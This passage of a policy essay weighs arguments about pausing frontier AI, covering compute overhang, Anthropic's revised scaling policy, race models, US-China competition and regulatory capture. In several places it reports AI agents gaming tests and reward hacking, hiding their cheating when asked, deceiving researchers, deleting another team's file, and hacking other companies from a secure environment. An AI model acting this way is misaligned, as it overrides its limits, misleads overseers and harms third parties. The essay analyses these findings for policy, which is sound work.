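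If AI becomes dangerous when it passes some threshold, steady scaling looks less safe, but overhang could still be harmful. The number of chips available when AI crosses the threshold affects how many copies can run and how quickly they can improve themselves. If the world's stock of chips triples during a pause, before anyone reaches the threshold, the transition to dangerous AI could be even faster. This is a reason to restrict chip production during a pause.

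### What would settle the matter

The most useful missing measurement is how much new methods help at different scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model's capability with a simple line:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Better methods might raise *b*, which gives everyone the same improvement whatever the size of their training runs, or *k*, which gives more to developers with more computing power. The study assumes that they raise *b*, but says that checking this would require direct evidence of how capability has improved at several fixed amounts of computing power, which it leaves for future work. If most of the improvement came from *k*, a halt to large runs would slow capability growth more than the standard estimates suggest.

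That would still leave open how many new methods researchers could find without large runs. A frontier developer could test this by limiting a research team to small training runs for a year, then letting it train one model with as much computing power as the company's best model had used at the start of that year. If methods normally improve 10-fold a year, a 10-fold gain in efficiency would mean that the restriction had not slowed progress. A gain of about 3-fold would mean progress at half speed, and a gain of about 1.3-fold would match the 12% row in the table. The team would have to work without seeing results from larger runs elsewhere, since there would be none in a general pause.

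## Whether less careful companies would take the lead

When one AI company stops training new models, its competitors can continue. Customers move to the newer models, governments turn to other companies for advice, and the paused company's safety researchers have only older systems to study. If that company was more careful than its rivals, less careful companies end up developing much the same technology.

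The displacement argument against a unilateral stop is that less careful companies would take the lead. It holds only if companies differ in how carefully they build AI and a delay is enough to make a company lose its lead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and the company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two, as ABC News notes. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which it hoped would start a "race to the top", with companies competing to have better safeguards. The policy also restricted Anthropic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures.

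When it replaced the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the 2023 announcement. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. This is some evidence that a careful company at the frontier can influence the others, although it comes from Anthropic itself. But publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, and rivals that did so might not have followed Anthropic in a pause.

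The February version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The US government had also shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. And one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

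Most of these problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. But one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also justifies the new approach mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet, so it gave up the promise in anticipation.

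Two narrower promises to delay remain. They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

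The first promise resembles the surgical pause described earlier. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, since the first doesn't apply if a rival is close, nor the second if a rival is careless. People make the displacement argument about this situation, in which Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic has accepted some checks on its use of the argument. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'.

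The change may have weakened the influence it was meant to protect, because a company that has to give up its strictest promises to keep competing sets a weaker example for others. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

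In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applied the same reasoning to a pause. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that the world needs. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. At the time, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that no other company had agreed.

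### When staying in the race does more harm than good

Suppose a careful company has a one in three chance of being the first to build superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if it gets there first and 30% if another company does. If it stays in the race, the overall risk is

⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 30% = 26.7%

If the company leaves, another company will certainly be first and the risk is 30%. Staying therefore lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points, as long as its presence has no other effect.

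But its presence could speed up the race. Rivals may release models sooner to keep up with it, investors may put more money into the whole industry, and other companies may copy its methods. If this adds more than 3.3 points to the risk, the company should leave. In general, the break-even point is

chance of being first × (risk if another company is first − risk if the careful company is first)

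A company that is only slightly safer than its rivals, or is unlikely to win, can therefore justify very little acceleration. If the risk with another company in the lead were 23% instead of 30%, the break-even point would fall to one percentage point.

A careful company has more reason to stay in the race if it can influence its rivals. If its example and research reduce the risk from its rivals from 30% to 28%, the overall risk with the company in the race is 25.3%. Its presence could then raise the overall risk by as much as 4.7 percentage points before leaving became the better choice.

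Leaving can also give a company influence, because governments would find it hard to ignore one that gave up its most valuable business and published specific evidence of danger. In the original example, if leaving had more than a one in three chance of producing rules that cut the risk to 20%, it would be the better choice even if the company's presence did not speed up the race. Anthropic clearly thinks the chance is lower, but no leading developer has ever tried leaving.

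The risk also depends on which rival gains. The 30% could be an average of two rivals with equal chances of winning, one as careful as the company that leaves (20%) and one much less careful (40%). If the careful rival gains all of the departing company's chance of winning, the risk is ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 40%, or 26.7%, the same as before. In that case, staying has no benefit that could offset any acceleration it causes. If the careless rival gains all of it, the risk rises to 33.3%. Comparing a careful company with the worst one in the industry is therefore a poor way to predict what would happen if the careful one stopped.

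### What more rivals do to the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team's ability at building AI is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, a disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*.

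A large *μ* means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. The other important quantity, enmity (*e*), measures how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then picks the safety level that is best for itself given what the others are doing.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

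| What each team knows | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 3 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each is less likely to win by being careful. Knowledge of ability also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team knows every other team's ability, the strongest always wins, but it is only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

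There are exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, extra rivals can make the race safer, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When ability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's ability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

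The model mostly suggests that a company would lower the risk by leaving the race. In every row of the table, the risk is lower with two teams than with three. If all three teams know each other's abilities before one drops out, the result depends on which one leaves. When the second-placed team leaves, the leader has more room to be careful, and the average risk falls from 53% to 19%. When the leader leaves, the risk stays at 53% on average, because the new leader has just as close a rival behind it.

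These results do not refute Anthropic's argument, which depends mainly on a careless company displacing a careful one. That cannot happen in the model, because all the teams have the same attitude to risk. The model does show how much an extra competitor might add to the risk. In the table, a third team adds between 11 and 33 points, many times the 3.3 points that would justify leaving in the earlier example. The inputs are invented, but the results give no reason to assume that acceleration is the smaller effect.

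Outside evaluators and published comparisons can also complicate plans to slow down. They can show companies that their rivals are being careful, but also how close those rivals are, and in the model, knowing how close they are usually makes the race worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that let teams be more careful than they would be on their own. Companies may need such agreements most once they can see how close the race is.

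### How much companies differ

The security startup Gray Swan has published the most recent comparison of how AI models behave when left to work on their own, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job. An agent might tamper with the scorer or cross a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test covers 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

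| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be due to chance, and OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the best-scoring models. This supports the idea that companies differ. The difference also matters for catastrophic risk because, as Faisal reports, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

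But scores also vary widely within companies. Google's models range from 8% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as the newer Claude Opus 5.5, so a company's position can evidently change a good deal from one model to the next. The order near the top is also less certain than it looks, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, or from just above OpenAI's best score to just below Google's.

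The ranking changes with the test as well. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On safeguards against chemical weapons, attackers got past Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% of single attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4%, a much narrower gap than the one between the extremes on cheating. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.)

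Earlier in 2026, the leading companies looked less impressive. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That summer Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, hacked other companies from a supposedly secure internal environment, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. Yet by December an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate of all.

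The displacement argument depends on how much the risk of catastrophe would change if one company were first instead of another, and none of these tests measures that. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks might reflect better alignment, or just more training against this kind of cheating. The tests also don't cover how well a company guards its models against theft or whether it would stop if it found something alarming.

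Still, these results suggest that the answer depends heavily on which company would replace which. They give little reason to expect more danger if Anthropic stopped and OpenAI took its place, but more reason if xAI did. People who defend a company's decision to continue by arguing that a less careful rival would replace it should therefore name the rival they expect to benefit.

### What a delay cost OpenAI

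OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal testing, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company was giving up a commercial advantage.

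Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is dated 17 November in Gray Swan's tracker. Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have come out. Google kept releasing models in the meantime, with three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November in the tracker. But OpenAI soon had a new flagship model, which cheated less than any other model Gray Swan tested.

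A rough calculation shows why a company can withstand a delay of this length. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If a company level with its rivals stopped improving its models for seven weeks, they could then handle tasks about three quarters as long as its rivals' models could. After a year, the figure would be one eighth. Customers might accept the gap left by a seven-week delay, especially from a company they trust, but they probably wouldn't accept the gap left by a year's delay.

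OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence about a pause because the company withheld only one model and could go on training others, using what it had learned from the failure. A closer precedent is the training halt that Altman said the July breach had forced on the company. However long the halt lasted, OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. Both episodes suggest that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks to fix a specific fault without losing its position. They don't show whether it could do the same through a halt of a year or more, which is what most supporters of a pause have in mind.

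### Rules that bind every company

The company-level argument is much weaker against a rule that applies to everyone. In the earlier example, suppose that a law delays all the companies equally and the extra time lowers the risk from each by five percentage points. The careful company still has a one in three chance of being first and keeps its influence, because its rivals are delayed too. The overall risk falls from 26.7% to 21.7%.

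Less careful companies could still gain some ground. If a safety standard were vague, a careful company might interpret it strictly and lose time while its rivals did the minimum. Companies might also cheat. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly kept training could take the lead. It thinks a credible pause would need agreed conditions for starting and ending it, someone to judge whether those conditions hold, and a way to check that everyone has stopped. Governments have built such systems for weapons, but it took them decades.

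These difficulties in enforcing a common rule are much smaller than the problem of one company stopping alone. Someone who opposes a binding American pause because a careless American company would take the lead has to explain how that company would escape the law, or else raise a different objection, such as competition from China or the risk of overhang.

Companies could also slow down together without a law, although antitrust rules may limit what they can agree to. OpenAI has moved closest to Anthropic's position. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that slowed progress on its own models. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. OpenAI has also joined Anthropic in promising access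 for outside evaluators. According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help, which is a reason to want common rules.

Meta is the clearest holdout from a coordinated slowdown, and Zuckerberg is more optimistic about AI's future. Meta signed the White House accord, but it is voluntary.

Meta's refusal matters more the closer it is to the leaders, because a voluntary pause longer than their lead would need Meta to join. Its refusal could also release Anthropic from one of its remaining promises, which lapses if even one careless competitor has a sufficiently advanced model. A federal law would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed with it.

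## Whether a less careful country would take the lead

A federal law could bind every American AI developer, but not Chinese ones. If the US slows down and China does not, China may be the first to build dangerous AI. Amodei gives this as a reason not to pause. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

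People who argue this way often treat three claims as one: that China would catch up with a slower US, that it would take less care over safety, and that a Chinese victory would be worse even if Chinese developers were just as careful, because an authoritarian government would control the result. Each needs its own evidence. The third claim doesn't matter to someone who fears only human extinction, since an AI that escapes human control is equally deadly whoever built it. But someone who fears permanent dictatorship may dread a Chinese lead even if Chinese developers are very careful.

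### A race between two countries

Carlsmith imagines two countries that can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. One country estimates the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

To compare these outcomes, we also need values for the worlds in which humanity survives. Suppose a world order led by your country is worth 1, a shared one 0.75, one led by the rival 0.5, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what each combination is worth to your country.

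| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Your country holds back | 0.2 | 0.675 |

If the rival holds back, rushing gives your country a 50% chance of an outcome worth 1, while restraint gives it a 90% chance of an outcome worth 0.75. Restraint is better, and remains so as long as the risk under joint restraint is below one in three. But if the rival rushes, your country should rush too.

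Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each will leave to catch a hare if he expects the other to leave, but would rather stay if the other stays. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking an agreement even if the other keeps it. A stag hunt is easier to solve because each side mainly needs confidence in the other. With these numbers, your country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will race can therefore be self-fulfilling.

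Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how high the risk is. Suppose rushing is equally dangerous whoever wins, and joint restraint removes four-fifths of the danger. If rushing carries a risk above about 29%, the race is a stag hunt, and neither country gains by cheating while the other holds back. Below that, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would gain by cheating even though it prefers joint restraint to a race. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore both want a treaty, but the person at 20% has much more reason to insist on inspections.

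A government that denies the risk altogether, which could be the American one, makes cooperation harder still. It values rushing alone at 1 and joint restraint at 0.75, so it will rush whatever its rival does. The other country, however worried, then does better by rushing too. The government that denies the risk may not even want an enforceable treaty, because it also values an even race at 0.75, and higher if it thinks it is ahead.

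In this example, your country gains 0.15 by joining the race against a rival that rushes. The gain would fall to 0.125 if the rival were as careful as your country, and to 0.05 if a world led by the rival were as good as one led by your country. With these values, the case for racing depends mostly on what the rival would do with superintelligence and only a little on its carelessness.

Carlsmith points out that a second project may also add danger, because either country's AI could escape control. Before counting this added danger, the average risk in the two-sided race above is 55%. For someone who cares only about extinction, joining makes sense only if the total risk stays below 60%, the risk if the rival races alone. With the values in the table, joining remains the better choice until the total reaches about 74%.

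### How far behind China is

Chinese models seemed to be closing the gap with US models for most of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

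The gap looked much wider in early December. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47. But the firm had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific tasks and more questions that it keeps private. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese industry commentary, reports that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 suspects that the new tests reveal a difference older ones missed. If so, China had not come as close as the summer's figures suggested.

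A gap in scores doesn't directly show how long China would need to close it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, instead counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, take to match proprietary models' earlier scores. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The research institute Brookings puts the Chinese lag at several months or more, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach nine months.

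These estimates differ by a factor of about three, but all are in months. They compare models that people outside the companies can test, so they leave out any lead American companies have in models they use only internally.

### Followers who learn from the leader

The current gap between US and Chinese models is only a starting point for judging a slowdown. According to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, the more useful figure is how large the gap would be if the US slowed. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, researchers and data, and what it gets from the US through smuggled chips, espionage, bought training environments and distillation.

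In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic calls China's use of the method "distillation attacks" and wants American policymakers to disrupt it. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention, because it plausibly adds a good deal to Chinese capabilities and the US could do something about it.

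If Chinese models depend heavily on distilling US ones, a US slowdown would slow China too, as the AI Futures Project argues. Distillation should also help more with catching up than with overtaking, because a model has less to learn from one it already matches. The claim that China keeps up mainly through distillation is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that it would race ahead if US models stopped improving.

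Suppose Chinese AI now advances as fast as American AI, but would slow to a fraction of that speed if American progress stopped. The table gives a rough estimate of how many months the US could stop before losing its lead.

| US lead at the start | China continues at full speed | At half speed | At a quarter of its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 36 |

If the US slowed down instead of stopping, it could gain the same total delay, spread over a longer period. The right-hand columns are optimistic, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up. After that they would have to rely more on their own work, and nobody knows how fast they would progress.

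American companies are already trying to make copying harder, which 祁 thinks will force Chinese developers to rely more on their own computing power, data and methods. 祁 also suspects that the US is pulling ahead again partly because its models now help build their successors. If so, Amodei's proposed waiting period before new models can be used in AI research would slow one of the processes that may be widening the American lead.

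Copying also makes it harder to stay ahead by racing. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling or stealing models. American companies are not on course to protect their models against a hostile state, and slower development would give them more time to do so.

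### Nine times as much computing power

Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the US could do it without losing its lead over China. In this analysis, companies would limit the computing power they spend on research but continue to deploy their models. Parrack concludes that the US could probably keep its lead, because its most important advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage puts the US several years ahead, while its lead in research is only a few months.

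A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one when their models are equally capable. The speedup is less than 3.5-fold because researchers can't speed up every task by running more experiments at once.

On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could match its Chinese rival's speed with about 29% of its own computing power. If it used twice as much as the rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have more than 40% of its computing power left for safety, security and customers.

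But if American research had been 1.9 times as fast, and followers could not copy it, the gap should have grown by almost a month every month. For much of 2026 it seemed to shrink. Copying, more efficient Chinese methods or an overestimate of the American advantage could explain this. More computing power therefore doesn't guarantee a growing lead unless companies also protect what they discover.

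Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computing power when the US can't, export controls might fail, or the US might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling is a serious problem because the nine-to-one ratio compares countries, and the American total is split among several competing companies. Any company with less than a ninth of that total would have less computing power than a Chinese project that pooled all of China's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how China can already train competitive models by concentrating its limited resources on a few important projects. The shortage mainly restricts how many such projects it can run and how widely it can deploy the results. RAND expects export controls to hurt more if training keeps requiring larger groups of chips.

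The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project earlier estimated that in 2024 the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of five to one, and expected little change through 2027 even with continued smuggling. If that ratio is more accurate and the advantage of individual companies is proportionally smaller, American research would be only about 1.4 times as fast as Chinese research.

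Amodei accepts that existing export controls have gaps. He wants the US to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But the controls could fail whether or not American companies slow down. A pause would make such a failure more harmful, although a government could tighten controls when it imposes the pause.

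Even if the US lost its research lead, it could deploy about nine times as much AI as China. Parrack imagines several US AI systems defending against each Chinese one that attacks. If China used half its computing power for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else.

This is a good answer to the fear that China would win a war or dominate the world economy with AI of similar ability, but a poor one to the fear that a careless Chinese developer would build a superintelligence nobody can control. Extra American AI workers might not help much against such a system, and they could be dangerous themselves if they had the same faults.

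### How much time the lead could buy

The most optimistic figure in the table of possible delays is three years, less than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires. On that view, a pause by the US alone would probably be too short to make AI safe, and pausing until China catches up might cost the US its lead with the safety problem still unsolved.

Lifland nevertheless wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it can without losing, while looking for ways to slow China. The US would be risking part of its lead to improve the chance of an agreement, so the pause could end before the safety problem is solved.

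Cheating could undermine an agreement. Carlsmith argues that the US might be able to confirm that China is not building new data centres, but would struggle to rule out a secret project using hidden chips to improve training methods. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability kept halving every eight months, a project with 1% of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in about four and a half years, and a project with one-ninth could do so in a little over two years. A pause would probably slow both projects down.

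Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments. Democracies might regulate their own companies while other countries left theirs unregulated. Even an agreement that everyone kept could give China time to catch up. He thinks no one can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

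### Whether China would be less careful

The evidence that Chinese developers would take less care is thin. One real difference is that leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company can't recall published weights if someone later finds a dangerous fault in the model. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights later that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

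Some critics of a slowdown think open models give China an advantage and that the US should release them too. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, notes that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and fears that developing countries will depend on Chinese AI. That would give China more influence, but it would be little evidence of which country is more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

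OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have behaved improperly towards them, according to Parrack. These incidents weaken the assumption that an American lead is safe, but they don't show that American developers are less careful than Chinese ones, because more capable agents can do more damage.

The claim that a Chinese victory would be worse even if China were equally careful depends more on political judgement than on tests of AI models. It also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first can turn it into lasting power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this view of the race, in which one country's gain is the other's loss. If several countries could build superintelligence within months of each other and none could dominate, a country would lose less by coming second than the earlier example assumes.

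### What China has said and done

In 2026 China has publicly favoured international rules for AI but rejected American attempts to restrict its access to chips. President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to move faster to build a system for managing AI security risks. Asked by reporters about Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Castillo and Chan.

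Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House published almost the same wording but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China then described dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

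In November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

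These steps don't show how China would respond to a serious American offer to slow down together. Beijing gave up little by accepting talks and an incident channel, and it has not promised to limit its models. But a government that refuses to slow down alone may still do so as part of an agreement, as in the stag hunt. China could also support AI governance mainly to weaken American export controls, and then evade any limits on its own developers.

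Anthropic argues that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed if the US first secures its lead in computing power. The earlier example gives this some support, because a country with little chance of winning has less to gain from racing. But a larger lead also gives the US more to gain from racing, and if demands for a slowdown come with tighter chip controls, China may see them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

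## Whether AI rules would be captured

A law or treaty to slow AI would need officials to fill in its details, inspect AI companies and decide when to change the limits. The companies would stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from those decisions, and they would usually know more about AI than the officials did.

The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why regulation often serves the regulated industry. If a rule adds a few dollars a year to each customer's bills, hardly any customer will campaign against it, but the few companies that collect the money have a strong incentive to hire lobbyists to defend it. Regulators also need technical knowledge, and the industry has most of it.

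In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, added that an industry does better with respectable allies. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed the legal competition for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. Companies can sincerely share the campaigners' fears and still end up with rules that mainly hurt their smaller rivals.

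Captured regulators can also miss the danger they were set up to prevent. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling in the US. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that a federal investigation found the agency had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies. The agency had also approved inspection reports without properly reviewing them. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil.

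Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) explains why AI may be especially vulnerable to regulatory capture. According to a summary of his argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. American lawmakers have relied on the industry for advice. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined a Senate subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented technology companies.

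### Three outcomes with different dangers

People who predict that AI rules would be captured may expect any of three outcomes. Large companies might get rules that shut out smaller rivals, they might get rules too weak to change much, or the government might use the rules to increase its own power. Opponents of regulation often warn of the third outcome along with the other two, though it is not strictly capture by an industry.

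Rules that shut out small companies would raise prices and give the remaining companies more power, but they might still lower the risk of catastrophe. In the model of racing teams described earlier, cutting the number of teams from five to three lowered the risk from 67% to 50% when each team knew only its own ability. Fewer companies would also find it easier to reach an agreement and check that the others were keeping it. The real reduction in risk would probably be smaller than in the model, because a safety rule would mostly shut out companies far behind the leaders, and the leaders would still be racing each other.

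Weak rules are a more obvious problem for someone who fears a catastrophe, but they are a poor reason to oppose a pause. In the earlier example, a failed pause was worse than no pause because of overhang and displacement, which happen only if some developers stop training models. If lobbyists weaken a pause until it requires only paperwork, every developer keeps training and the risk stays at about 30%.

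The table starts with a pause that is as likely to work as to do harm, and shows four ways lobbying might affect it.

| Effect of lobbying | Pause works (15% risk) | Pause changes nothing (30%) | Pause does harm (40%) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Weakens good and harmful pauses equally | 30% | 40% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Weakens only good pauses | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30.5% |
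| Turns good pauses into harmful ones | 30% | 0% | 70% | 32.5% |

If lobbying weakens every pause equally, attempting one is less useful, but the risk never rises above 30%. Capture justifies opposing a pause only if it is selective, for example if it leaves harmful versions of a pause intact or produces a law that restrains careful companies but not careless ones.

A toothless law can also do harm by making people feel safe. In the second row, this false comfort would have to raise the risk under such a law from 30% to almost 34% before the attempt did more harm than good. A weak law could do more damage if it replaced a strong one. For example, a weak federal law could override stronger state laws. This would have a similar effect to a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

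Rules that serve the state could raise the risk even if they were strict and well enforced. For instance, a government might halt commercial AI development while its armed forces kept developing AI in secret.

### Shutting out smaller rivals

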